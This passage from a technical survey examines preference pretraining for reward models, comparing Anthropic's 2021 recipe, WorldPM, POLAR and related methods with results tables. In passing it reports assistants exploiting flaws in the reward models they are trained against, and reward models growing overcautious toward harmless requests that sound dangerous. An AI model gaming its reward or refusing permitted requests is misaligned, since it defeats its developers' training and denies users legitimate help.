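Before training, the researchers converted each ranked pair into two others by putting a label in front of the text. If people preferred A to B, the new pairs are:

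GOOD: A > BAD: A

BAD: B > GOOD: B

Each new pair contains a single text under two labels, and the model should give the higher score to the version with the correct label. Askell and colleagues call these pairs binary because the model learns to sort texts into good and bad instead of comparing A with B directly. Converting the data this way doubles the number of pairs, from 8.3 million to 16.6 million. The researchers chose binary pairs because they transferred better to later tasks than ranked ones. This is probably because they leave the model with less of a fixed ranking to unlearn.

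The GOOD and BAD labels are relative, though they look absolute. A Stack Exchange answer that scores 3 is labeled GOOD if it happens to be paired with an answer that scores 1, and BAD if it is paired with one that scores 5. A single label is therefore weak evidence of how good a text is, but over millions of pairs a model can learn how often a certain kind of text scores higher than the text it is paired with.

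### The training recipe

Preference pretraining made one pass over the data, with 512 pairs per weight update and at most 1,024 tokens per text. The learning rate, which sets how far an update moves the weights, was a tenth of its language-model pretraining value in this stage and a hundredth of it in preference fine-tuning, which used 32 pairs per update. Smaller updates make a later stage less likely to erase what the network learned earlier.

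The researchers also added a special token to the end of every text and had the model produce its score there, which raised accuracy both with and without preference pretraining. They suggest two reasons. A word or two at the end of a statement can reverse its meaning, so the model benefits from a signal that the text is complete. Without the token, the model would also have to predict where the text might end and produce a sensible score at each of those points.

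The loss in preference pretraining had two parts:

L = λ · L(preference) + μ · L(language)

The first part is the Bradley-Terry loss, and the second is the ordinary language-model pretraining loss on the better text in the pair. Askell and colleagues set both λ and μ to 1, so the model learned both to score texts and to predict them. In a relabelled pair, the "better" sequence can be a weak answer with BAD in front of it. The recipe as written therefore also trains the model to predict weak answers, but under the correct label.

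### The effect of the language-modelling loss

To test whether both parts were necessary, the researchers varied the loss in the preliminary stage and kept preference fine-tuning the same. They show results for models trained first on Reddit pairs and then to judge summaries or continuations of everyday scenes, and report similar patterns for the other data sets.

| Loss in preference pretraining | Accuracy compared with skipping the stage |
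|---|---|
| Preference loss alone | higher with very few fine-tuning pairs, then lower |
| Language-modelling loss alone | about the same |
| Both together | consistently higher |

Training only to predict well-liked comments did not help, so the benefit of the full recipe depends on the votes and not just on more Reddit text. But training on the preference loss alone, the only part of the recipe that uses the votes to train scores, eventually left the models worse than if the stage had been skipped.

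Askell and colleagues suspect that a model trained only on the preference loss learns trivial features, such as text length or the frequency of certain tokens, that predict votes but help little on other tasks. Relabelling does not prevent this. Although the two sequences in a binary pair are almost the same length, the model can still lower its loss by matching long texts with GOOD if popular answers tend to be long. Predicting the next word requires a much richer understanding of the text, so the language-modelling loss would lead the model to learn more substantial features.

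This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not measure whether their models relied on length. The results would also fit a simpler explanation, that the preference loss gradually erodes pretrained abilities that don't help predict votes, while the language-modelling loss keeps them in use. The combined loss may also be unnecessary in some settings. Wang and colleagues trained *WorldPM* with only the Bradley-Terry loss, using about 10,000 pairs per update instead of 512, and still report gains after fine-tuning.

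### Gains with few fine-tuning pairs

The main experiment used seven pretrained language models without instruction tuning. They ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. The researchers fine-tuned each model on seven tasks, five of them from the Ethics benchmark. They did this once directly after language-model pretraining and once after preference pretraining on the full mixture, then compared accuracy on held-out examples.

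| Task | What the model has to score higher |
|---|---|
| Learn to Summarize | the summary that a labeler preferred |
| HellaSwag | the most sensible continuation of an everyday event |
| Commonsense Morality | the correct verdict on whether an action is acceptable |
| Deontology | the correct verdict on a claim about duties and rules |
| Justice | the correct verdict on a claim about fairness and desert |
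| Virtue | the correct verdict on whether a character shows a trait |
| Utilitarianism | the more pleasant of two similar scenarios |

With 500 fine-tuning pairs, preference pretraining clearly raised the average accuracy of models with more than about a billion parameters, but smaller models did not appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but by less. Askell and colleagues plot the averages without giving their values. The averages also combine tasks that responded differently, and the researchers claim a significant improvement in "most cases", so the overall pattern is more reliable than any value read off the graphs.

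Preference pretraining helped even when the pairs came from only one of Stack Exchange, Reddit or Wikipedia. Combining the scores of two summarisation models, one with preference pretraining on Reddit and the other on Stack Exchange, added only about half a percentage point of accuracy, so the two sources seem to have given the models much the same help with summaries.

Loss in preference pretraining did not reliably predict how much a model benefited from it. The 52-billion-parameter model did worse on held-out public pairs than the trend from the smaller models predicted, but it gained considerably more from the stage than they did. Askell and colleagues could not explain the worse-than-predicted result, but list too little data, unavoidable noise in the votes and poorly chosen training settings as possible causes.

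Part of the advantage at 500 pairs may come from starting with a trained output layer. At 32 pairs per update, one pass over 500 pairs allows only about 16 small updates, and a model that skipped preference pretraining has to train a new output layer from scratch in those updates. This is consistent with the results for the preference loss alone, which helped at first and then stopped helping. But it would not explain why the combined loss kept its lead, or why, as the researchers report, preference pretraining often raised the accuracy at which fine-tuning levelled off.

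The choice of tasks is a bigger limitation. Of the seven tasks, only Learn to Summarize, which uses the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues collected, resembles the data developers gather for RLHF. The five Ethics tasks dominate the average, and four of them have correct answers, so those four test classification more than preference. None of the seven involves conversations with an assistant. The researchers also did not use these reward models in reinforcement learning, so they did not test their expectation that a more accurate reward model would produce a better assistant.

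Wang and colleagues also object that the study was limited to 5,000 human preference samples and tested models only on examples like those used for fine-tuning. The first objection is a little harsh, because the summarisation task had 64,000 training pairs, although the main comparison stops at 5,000. The second is more serious, because accuracy on familiar examples is weak evidence of how well the scores will hold up once reinforcement learning has changed an assistant's responses.

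### Human text against model text

People wrote both texts in all of these public pairs. Askell and colleagues also tried pairing human text with machine text. These pairs are much easier to obtain, because any good piece of human writing can serve as the better text and a language model can write the worse one on the same subject.

To build the new pairs from the Reddit data, they first fine-tuned a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to imitate the better comments. They then kept the better comment in each pair and replaced the worse one with a comment generated by this model. The new set had as many pairs as the old one, so the two were directly comparable.

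The human-against-model pairs transferred significantly better to HellaSwag and somewhat better to Learn to Summarize, but results on the Ethics tasks were mixed. The researchers suspect that the advantage comes from machine-written text in the tests. Language models wrote all the wrong answers in HellaSwag and many of the summaries, while people wrote all the text in the Ethics tasks.

If that is right, the gain on HellaSwag may have little to do with preferences. A model that has learned to recognise machine writing can reject the wrong continuations without judging whether they make sense. This skill would help little in RLHF, where a language model usually writes both responses. Another experiment in the project also suggests that spotting machine text is different from judging quality. The researchers trained models to tell, token by token, whether a person or a language model had written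 a text, then used them to rank candidate answers in a word-prediction test. The ranking was much worse than one based on an ordinary language model's probabilities.

The summarisation result is harder to dismiss because labelers often chose between two machine-written summaries. A reward model that has learned the typical faults of machine text could be better at identifying the worse summary. Askell and colleagues thought the method deserved further investigation but used pairs of human texts for their main results.

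### Use in Anthropic's 2022 assistant

In Anthropic's next project, Bai and colleagues used preference pretraining for all their reward models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They used the same mixture of Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia pairs, reduced learning rates and end-of-text token, and then fine-tuned the models on crowdworkers' comparisons.

They say almost nothing about what the stage contributed. They report no results for a reward model that skipped it, and the end-of-text token is the only element of the recipe they credit with an improvement. When comparing their work with similar projects at other companies, they name data collection, preference modelling and reinforcement learning as the only essential steps. Preference modelling could include both the preliminary stage and fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether they considered the preliminary stage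 essential.

The 2021 results suggest that the benefit of preference pretraining was modest by the end of the project. Crowdworkers supplied about 160,000 comparisons, more than thirty times the 5,000 at which the gain had already shrunk. But open-ended conversation is far more varied than any of the seven earlier tasks, so each comparison covers a smaller share of what the reward model has to judge. The largest model also had 52 billion parameters, well within the range where preference pretraining had helped.

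Even a small gain in accuracy could have been useful. Bai and colleagues fitted a formula to their helpfulness results in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the logarithm is natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point. By that estimate, a preliminary stage that added one point would take some computing time but save developers from having to double the number of comparisons they collect.

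The preferences of Stack Exchange's voters had some influence on the assistant's starting point as well as on the reward model. Reinforcement learning started from a language model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though it had just read a long prompt of exemplary conversations. Half of the text for this training came from Stack Exchange, with the question as the user's message and a top-rated answer as the assistant's reply.

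### Later recipes

Anthropic's later papers are less explicit about preference pretraining. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model on human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness. They say they followed the process of the earlier assistant project, which implies preference pretraining but does not name it. A glossary in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) defines a preference model as a pretrained language model fine-tuned on comparisons. It mentions no stage in between, but a one-line definition is weak evidence that Anthropic had abandoned preference pretraining.

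Other researchers adopted parts of the method. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023), which fits reward models to customised preferences, also combines a ranking loss with a language-modelling loss. Two projects from 2025 kept a preliminary stage but removed human preferences from it. In one of them, *GRAM*, a language model first learns to write two responses to each prompt, which is meant to teach it how responses relate to prompts and to each other. It then trains on preference labels.

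*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) first trains a model to tell the outputs of different policies apart, without any standard for which output is better. The model then learns the human standard from a shorter round of fine-tuning on ranked responses. Anthropic's human-against-model pairs from 2021 similarly teach a model to recognise where a text came from, but they always treat the human text as better.

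Most published recipes skip preference pretraining. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) both describe a standard method that goes directly from supervised fine-tuning to training a reward model on collected comparisons. Such overviews simplify, and a company may use preference pretraining without disclosing it, but the stage clearly did not become a standard part of RLHF.

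One likely reason is that comparison pairs are less scarce than they were. Skywork's pool of 40 million pairs is nearly five times the size of Anthropic's public mixture, and its largely machine-written text resembles an assistant's output more closely than forum posts do. A developer who can get millions of such pairs has less need for votes on human writing.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless returned to forum votes in 2025, taking all the training pairs for *WorldPM* from Stack Exchange. They describe the Anthropic study as one of the few earlier attempts to use such votes, and note that it measured how preference pretraining helped fine-tuning but did not examine the effect of scaling up the pretraining itself.

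## Larger preliminary stages and their effect on accuracy

For the WorldPM project of May 2025, Wang and colleagues, from the Qwen team and Fudan University, trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million preference pairs and tracked what improved as the data grew. Other researchers have built preliminary stages that don't need votes.

### Training on 15 million pairs

Wang and colleagues took their pairs from Stack Exchange after comparing it with Reddit and Quora. For each question, they drew two answers with different net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), counting the asker's acceptance as an extra upvote. The pairs contain roughly 30 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to pretrain language models.

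Two answers could form a pair if they differed by a single vote, even if both were popular and Anthropic's rounded scores would have treated them as equal. To check whether narrow margins weaken the data, Wang and colleagues trained separate models on pairs with margins of 1–2, 3–5, 6–10 and at least 11 votes. Training on the narrowest margins gave 79.9% on the original RewardBench, compared with 84.2% to 85.5% for the wider ones. On RM-Bench, accuracy fell as the margins widened, from 75.2% for the narrowest to 71.1% for the widest. The margin probably matters a little, but in different directions on different tests, although Wang and colleagues conclude that it does not matter.

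The main runs started from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. The paper does not specify whether these were the pretrained or the instruction-tuned versions. Training made one pass over the data, in 1,536 updates of about 10,000 pairs each. The researchers chose large updates because, in a trial with the 7-billion-parameter model, larger ones gave better results for the same number of updates. But 256 updates of 40,000 pairs also use sixteen times as much data as 256 updates of 2,500, so the trial cannot separate the effect of update size from the effect of more data.

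### Loss on adversarial and objective tests

The researchers measured the Bradley-Terry loss on 12 test sets throughout training. Three sets were adversarial, six were objective (covering code, mathematics, knowledge and precise instructions), and three recorded subjective preferences. Loss on the subjective sets did not fall with more data.

| Model size | Adversarial tests | Objective tests |
|---|---|---|
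| 1.5 billion | loss falls on all three | no improvement on any |
| 7 billion | loss falls on all three | weak fall on two, rise on some of the hardest |
| 72 billion | loss falls on all three | loss falls on all six |

On the adversarial tests, the loss fell as a power law, so each doubling of the data multiplied it by about the same factor. Wang and colleagues infer that reward models are easy to fool partly because developers train them on too little data. This is encouraging for RLHF, where an assistant trained against a reward model tends to find whatever flaws the reward model overlooks.

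The paper describes the objective results as emergence, an ability that appears only in larger models. Another explanation is that forum votes can teach a model to favour correct answers only if it can already recognise them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that cannot recognise correct answers to the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, one of the objective tests, will not learn to do so from the votes. The experiment used only three model sizes, so it cannot establish whether there is a threshold between 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, or where it is.

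A reward model's loss can rise without its accuracy falling if the model becomes more confident while making the same number of mistakes. If it ranks a pair wrongly by a score difference of 3, for example, the loss on that pair is about 3.05, more than four times the loss from guessing. Overconfidence could partly explain the 7-billion-parameter model's results on the hardest tests.

The training loss of the largest model dropped suddenly at about 12.6 million pairs, while the gradients spiked and then subsided. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and suggest that the model had found a more general representation of preference. Training used each pair only once, so repeated exposure cannot explain the drop. But it happened in one run, and an unusual batch of pairs could also make the gradients spike. A version of the model saved after 5 million pairs already brought substantial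 gains in fine-tuning, so the benefits of the preliminary stage do not depend on the drop.

### Fine-tuning with and without the stage

A more useful test for developers is whether the preliminary stage still helps after preference fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the plain Qwen2.5 and WorldPM versions of the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter models on three data sets. The data sets were HelpSteer2, with about 7,000 pairs; UltraFeedback, from which they took about 100,000 pairs; and an RLHFlow project collection, with about 800,000 pairs.

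The paper gives gains as percentages of the starting score, which makes them look larger than they are. A rise from 78.87 to 86.60 appears as 9.8%, for example, although it is 7.7 percentage points. These are some of the accuracies for the 7-billion-parameter model, without and then with the stage:

| Test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffsetBias (adversarial) | 78.87 → 86.60 | 81.68 → 82.94 | 83.43 → 85.69 |
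| RewardBench reasoning | 88.02 → 96.44 | 92.35 → 95.39 | 95.91 → 96.82 |
| RM-Bench mathematics | 70.70 → 75.99 | 72.12 → 75.71 | 76.56 → 80.43 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 58.81 → 57.34 | 57.42 → 57.03 | 62.09 → 62.38 |
| RewardBench safety | 90.68 → 94.53 | 91.76 → 89.46 | 90.88 → 92.03 |

On OffsetBias and RewardBench reasoning, the model fine-tuned on 7,000 pairs after the preliminary stage beat the model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs without it. But on a set of competition mathematics problems, the model fine-tuned on 800,000 pairs did better, scoring 78.98 to the other's 71.64.

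Averaging the changes over all 18 reward-model tests in the paper gives a fairer picture than its most striking results. The figures below are in percentage points:

| Tests | 7B model: 7K pairs | 7B: 100K | 7B: 800K | 72B model: 7K pairs | 72B: 100K | 72B: 800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (8) | +2.6 | +2.1 | +1.6 | +5.2 | +3.3 | +0.8 |
| Adversarial (3) | +4.8 | +1.4 | +1.3 | +3.4 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
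| Safety (4) | +2.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Subjective (3) | +1.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| All 18 | +2.6 | +1.2 | +1.3 | +3.3 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

When fine-tuning data were scarce, the 72-billion-parameter model gained more from the preliminary stage than the smaller model did. With the largest fine-tuning set, of 800,000 pairs, it gained almost nothing, and its RM-Bench mathematics score fell from 87.81 to 86.20. Wang and colleagues do not report how much scores vary between repeated runs, so a one-point change on a single test means little. The three fine-tuning sets also differ in who labelled them and which subjects they cover, so the shrinking gains cannot be attributed to the sets' size alone.

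The losses on adversarial tests are odd because the WorldPM model was about 90% accurate on two of the three before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on UltraFeedback left the 7-billion-parameter version at 82.94% on one of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning easily disrupts what the model has learned about the flaws these tests target, pulling its accuracy towards what the fine-tuning set alone would produce. If so, gentler fine-tuning might preserve more of the benefit. Anthropic's 2021 recipe, for example, used a much lower learning rate for fine-tuning than for preference pretraining.

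Safety accuracy did not improve consistently at 72 billion parameters. During the preliminary stage, models continued to recognise harmful content but became worse at judging answers to harmless requests that only sound dangerous. The researchers suspect that the models were becoming more cautious. On one test of harmlessness, the fine-tuning data affected scores far more than the preliminary stage did. Without the stage, the large model scored 69.42 after training on the 7,000 pairs and 60.47 after training on the 800,000. Adding the stage changed each score by less than a point.

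All of these accuracies include a correction for style. The researchers combined each reward-model score with the length and formatting of the responses, using weights fitted to the test set, so that a model would not score lower just for weighting style differently from the labelers. Reward models get no such correction in use, and without it the smaller model's gains on adversarial tests were much larger. Its accuracy on OffsetBias rose from 63.76 to 82.40 with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs and from 73.54 to 80.50 with 800,000. The large model's accuracy still fell slightly with 800,000 pairs, from 83.18 to 81.90.

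### From reward-model accuracy to better assistants

Wang and colleagues also used the fine-tuned reward models for best-of-N selection, choosing among 64 responses from an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model of the same size. They scored the chosen responses on Arena Hard, a benchmark that uses an AI judge. At 7 billion parameters, the preliminary stage raised the score from 65.88 to 70.27 with 7,000 fine-tuning pairs, and from 72.41 to 74.62 with 800,000. At 72 billion parameters, the gains were 1.2 and 0.4 points. Scores on AlpacaEval, which also uses an AI judge, usually rose too, but the smaller model's score fell from 53.24 to 50.97 with 800,000 pairs.

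To test the preliminary stage in reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Qwen's own comparison data, one that had gone through the stage and one that had not. They then used GRPO to train QwQ-32B, a Qwen reasoning model, against each reward model.

| Test | Without the stage | With the stage |
|---|---|---|
| In-house: mathematics | 60.06 | 62.37 |
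| In-house: code | 56.63 | 64.51 |
| In-house: open questions | 70.32 | 71.42 |
| In-house: creative writing | 73.52 | 78.07 |
| In-house: following instructions | 61.19 | 66.22 |
| Arena Hard | 91.06 | 93.13 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 8.56 | 8.62 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.90 | 91.04 |

Every score rose, but the largest gains were on in-house tests that outsiders cannot check. In their summary, Wang and colleagues report gains of 4% to 8% on these tests, but only three of the five gains fall in that range. On the public tests, the score rose 2.1 points on Arena Hard and barely rose on the other two, where both assistants already scored highly. Wang and colleagues do not give the size of Qwen's own data set, so readers cannot tell from this result whether the stage helps when a developer has plenty of fine-tuning data.

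### Learning which model wrote a text

Forum votes are free, but they are limited in number and apply to text that people wrote. POLAR, the method in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Fudan, instead trains a reward model to recognise whether the same language model wrote two texts. Developers can produce labelled examples for this task in any quantity.

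The reasoning starts from the penalty that keeps an assistant close to its starting point in RLHF. For a starting model π₀ and a penalty of strength β, one can work out which reward would make some target model π* the ideal end of training:

r(x, y) = β · log[ π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a constant for the prompt

A response earns a high reward if the target model is much more likely to write it than the starting model is. On this view, a reward function describes the difference between two language models, so a network that has learned to detect such differences should be a good basis for any reward model. The formula motivates POLAR but does not fully justify it, because the formula requires the probability of a text under each model, whereas POLAR predicts from single samples whether two texts come from the same source.

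To make a training example, the developers took the opening of a document from a language-model pretraining corpus and had one model write two continuations, A₁ and A₂. A second model wrote a third, B. The reward model takes two continuations at a time, one as the reference and one as the candidate, and the loss is:

L = −log σ( r(p, A₁, A₂) − r(p, A₁, B) )

Here p is the opening of the document and σ is the logistic function. This is the Bradley-Terry loss again, but "preferred" now means "written by the same model as the reference". Training lowers the score of the second model's continuation even when that continuation is better.

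The developers generated text with 184 models, including 78 versions of a single model saved at different points in its training. They generated 3.6 trillion tokens for a reward model with 7 billion parameters and used 0.94 trillion for one with 1.8 billion. Both reward models started from pretrained InternLM2.5 models. Nearly all the text continued ordinary documents, and about 1% answered instructions.

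Fine-tuning introduces human judgments of quality. Annotators ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response served as a reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst. Before fine-tuning, when it had been trained only to recognise authors, the 1.8-billion-parameter model agreed with human rankings 66.3% of the time on average, about as often as a simple measure of each response's similarity to the reference (65.5%). Fine-tuning raised the model's agreement to 74.0%.

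### POLAR's results and its need for a reference

The POLAR paper's most prominent comparisons with earlier reward models are on particular kinds of task. On science and technology questions, for example, POLAR-7B scored 81.0% and the best earlier model 54.8%. The overall difference is much smaller, with the 1.8-billion-parameter version of POLAR averaging 74.0% across 12 kinds of task and a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model averaging 72.4%. Some of the same researchers also helped create the main benchmark, RMB, which relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments.

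POLAR's lead was clearer in reinforcement learning. The developers trained four instruction-tuned assistants with PPO and tested them on 20 benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score rose from 47.36 to 56.33 with POLAR-7B, and to 49.64 with a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model that Qwen had fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's average rose from 64.49 to 70.47 with POLAR and to 67.15 with WorldPM.

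These comparisons mix the preliminary stage with other differences, especially the reference answer. Ablations on InternLM3-8B-Instruct separate them:

| Reward model used to train the assistant | 1.8B version | 7B version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.49 | 56.49 |
| Fine-tuning only, no reference | 57.60 | 59.73 |
| Fine-tuning only, with a reference | 59.45 | 60.76 |
| Preliminary stage and fine-tuning, with a reference | 62.60 | 63.18 |

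The preliminary stage accounts for 2.4 of the 6.7 points gained with the 7-billion-parameter version and about half of the gain with the smaller version. Models trained without it predicted human rankings about as well as POLAR and fell behind only in reinforcement learning, so a developer who looked only at pairwise accuracy would have missed most of the benefit.

During reinforcement learning, POLAR needs a reference answer for every prompt. The developers collected 1.25 million of them from GPT-4o, o1, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. Copying these stronger models explains only a small part of the assistants' gains. When the developers fine-tuned the assistants directly on the same references, InternLM3-8B stayed at 56.44 and Qwen2.5-7B got slightly worse. Qwen2.5-32B improved from 64.49 to 65.82, but it reached 70.47 with POLAR-7B.

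Two examples in the paper show how strongly the reference affects the scores. One prompt asks how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference gives the correct number in a short sentence. A copy of the reference scores 0.69 and a rewording scores −1.34. A response that counts the letters and reaches the same number scores −6.48, which is closer to the −9.52 for a wrong answer than to the score for the rewording. The other prompt asks for a witty one-sentence summary of *Dune*. An acceptable original joke scores −6.92, while a near-copy of the reference that moves the story to a world of wizards scores −7.71. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap gives the original joke only about a 69% chance of being preferred over the near-copy. A single reference suits questions with one right answer better than requests with many good ones, though the developers suggest several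 references for the latter.

Reward models that learn to tell sources apart and then stay fixed pose a further risk. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) warns that, as an assistant changes, such a model can keep rewarding cues that no longer distinguish the assistant's responses from the human examples it should imitate. Its method therefore retrains the discriminator on the assistant's recent responses. POLAR's wide range of source models may reduce the problem, but POLAR does not retrain the reward model in this way.

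### Other stages without votes

Smaller projects have tried making pairs with fewer resources. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on pairs built from the beginnings and endings of web documents, using only 11 million tokens of mainly mathematical text. They report steady gains on both versions of RewardBench for base models of different families and sizes. An online summary of the paper puts the largest gain on RewardBench 2 at 7.7 points. POLAR-7B used over 300,000 times as many tokens, so even a modest gain from this method would need comparatively little data. The researchers call the work a pilot study.

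*GRAM* trained instruction-tuned Llama models to write pairs of responses, using 400,000 pairs from a preference data set with the labels ignored. After fine-tuning on labelled pairs, the 8-billion-parameter version scored 11.0 points higher on RewardBench than a standard reward model, but only 5.1 points higher than a generative judge trained without this preliminary stage. Those 5.1 points include the effect of label smoothing, which trains the model towards 90% confidence in each label instead of 100%. *GRAM* describes label smoothing as critical to its results, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the preliminary stage. A successor, *GRAM-R²* (2025), has a model label unlabelled pairs and adds them to its own training data.

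*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) studied models that handle images. It left the base model unchanged and trained only a small output layer, with a few thousand weights, to score a web caption above an altered version of the same caption. With a 32-billion-parameter base model, this matched or beat GPT-4o on three benchmarks. The method used labelled data only to choose which of the base model's layers to read from, and this choice made a difference of 5.8 points. The base model may therefore already contain much of what a reward model needs, and a preliminary stage may work partly by making it easier to read out.

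The same work gives a reason to be cautious about every accuracy figure in this area. Two output layers trained on separate halves of the altered captions scored the same on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether captions described things not in the picture. Training the layer instead on an assistant's own outputs reduced the assistant's hallucinations but lowered the layer's score on every reward benchmark.

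### When a preliminary stage pays

Neither WorldPM nor POLAR appears to have been independently replicated. The closest evidence is a comparison in the POLAR paper, where WorldPM gave better average results than the four other existing reward models with all four assistants. But WorldPM was by far the largest of those reward models, and three Fudan researchers worked on both projects.

A preliminary stage helps most when a developer has only a few thousand comparisons. With 7,000 pairs, WorldPM raised scores by an average of 2.6 and 3.3 points for the two model sizes. With 100,000 pairs, the gain was a little over one point, mostly in mathematics, code and knowledge. With 800,000 pairs, the stage helped the 72-billion-parameter model little but still made the 7-billion-parameter model noticeably harder to fool. An earlier experiment in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) suggests that the two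 stages must also contain different information. A second round of training on the same judgments in another form barely changed the RewardBench score (93.0 before, 92.9 after), while new judgments raised it to 93.7.

Small models gain less from pretraining on votes. Askell and colleagues saw no benefit below about a billion parameters, and Qwen's 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only on adversarial tests. POLAR, which trains models to tell authors apart, helped a 1.8-billion-parameter model more than the larger one, perhaps because this task does not require knowing which answer is right.

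POLAR's preliminary stage is expensive. Training the 7-billion-parameter version took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the training text. Assuming that compute grows with parameters times tokens, training took about twelve times as much compute as WorldPM needed for a model ten times the size. Fine-tuning took eight GPU-hours. Even at one dollar per GPU-hour, the preliminary stage would have cost more than another 150,000 human labels at the highest price that Liu and colleagues estimate. POLAR's developers claim a large saving in labels, but their comparison lists 40 million pairs for an early Skywork model that had about 80,000, as their own appendix notes. The preliminary stage makes more economic sense if many projects share one pretrained reward model.

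Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of reward models mainly to poor preference data. Their millions of curated pairs, mostly about assistants' responses, are a direct alternative to forum votes. *WildReward* (2026) instead uses feedback from ordinary users' interactions with language models. It needs no annotated pairs and reports results comparable to those of conventional reward models. A developer with access to either kind of data has less need for a separate preliminary stage.

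Gains in accuracy also matter only if they improve the assistant. Malik and colleagues, who ran PPO with 17 reward models, cite earlier work in which reward models with different benchmark accuracy produced similar assistants. WorldPM's largest gains at 72 billion parameters were in mathematics, code and knowledge, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that developers can increasingly use automatic checks instead of a learned reward in these areas. They still consider a learned reward indispensable for subjective judgments, but the preliminary stage added at most 1.4 points there.

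## Whether preference pretraining teaches a general notion of preference

A model that has trained on forum votes needs fewer comparisons to learn to judge summaries, so something it learned from the votes must help with both tasks. Researchers have made claims of very different strength about what that is:

- The starting-point claim is that the stage leaves the model with weights from which fine-tuning goes better. This could be true even if voters and labelers had no standard in common, for instance because the stage has already trained the output layer.
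- The shared-features claim is that the model learns to recognise qualities, such as completeness or accuracy, that people value in many subjects.
- The unified-preference claim is that forum voters, paid labelers and everyone else express one underlying human preference, which a model can learn from enough votes.

### How the papers word it

Askell and colleagues wanted to improve sample efficiency, which requires only that preference pretraining be a useful starting point for later training. They go a little further when they report that each public data set helped on a variety of tasks, "even though there may not be any obvious similarities between the datasets". They did not believe in a unified preference, and they relabelled the pairs because forum voters and later labelers may rank texts very differently.

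Bai and colleagues treat preference pretraining as one of three training phases. They describe the learning rates, data sources and text lengths, but not what this phase teaches the model.

Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that "World Preference embodies a unified representation of human preferences", and they conclude from their experiments that human preferences do not depend on the subject under discussion. They are more guarded in their closing discussion, where they write that progress on subjective judgments will depend more on better annotation and better ways of modelling preferences than on additional pretraining data.

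### Transfer between unlike tasks

The 2021 experiments support well the claim that preference pretraining gives fine-tuning a better starting point. Pretraining on any one of the three public sources raised average accuracy after fine-tuning, even though votes on Stack Exchange answers, for example, have no obvious connection with choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday event. But because fine-tuning also changes the weights, we can't tell from this result whether pretraining taught the model anything about quality or only made it easier to train.

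Wang and colleagues ran a more direct test by leaving out the fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources. The table shows accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes, a group of five tests with checkable answers, and three general benchmarks.

| Source of votes | Arena votes | Checkable answers | RMB | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, all sites | 62.8 | 62.1 | 76.7 | 84.4 | 72.5 |
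| Its mathematics site only | 62.9 | 62.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
| Its programming site only | 63.3 | 63.0 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 74.9 |
| Its other sites | 62.7 | 62.0 | 76.2 | 85.7 | 72.3 |
| Reddit | 55.1 | 59.4 | 59.5 | 77.0 | 60.7 |
| Quora | 60.2 | 57.7 | 66.1 | 69.0 | 60.9 |

A model trained only on votes about mathematics answers predicted Arena visitors' choices as well as one trained on the whole of Stack Exchange. RewardBench and RM-Bench include mathematics and code, which may have helped the model there, but this can't explain its result on Arena, where visitors ask about anything. The Arena result is good evidence for the shared-features claim, since the features that distinguish popular mathematics answers from unpopular ones also helped predict which of two chatbot responses visitors would prefer. The mathematics and programming rows are identical on two benchmarks, which may be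 a coincidence or a copying error.

However, Qwen2.5 may not have learned those features from the votes. It had already been trained on trillions of tokens and may have already represented the difference between a careful answer and a careless one. If so, almost any competent set of comparisons would teach the new output layer to use that representation, and the subject of the comparisons would matter little. The experiment also lacks a simple baseline, such as a model trained to prefer the longer answer, to show how much of the transfer depends on superficial features.

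The same table counts against a unified preference. The choice of website mattered a great deal, even though the subject hardly mattered within Stack Exchange. A model trained on Reddit votes predicted Arena votes only 5 points better than guessing. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues describe consistent preferences among "users within the same forum community", which is a much narrower finding than a preference common to humanity.

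They attribute the gap between websites to the quality of the data. To check this, they used Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter reward model as a filter and discarded pairs in which it scored the less popular answer higher. Quora's RewardBench score rose from 69.0 to 85.4, while Stack Exchange's rose only from 84.4 to 84.9, as expected if Quora's votes were noisy. But filtering keeps only votes that match an existing reward model, so the new model partly learns the old one's judgments. Quora's users might have had consistent preferences that differed from the existing model's, and the filter would have removed those too.

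### Why binary pairs transferred better than ranked ones

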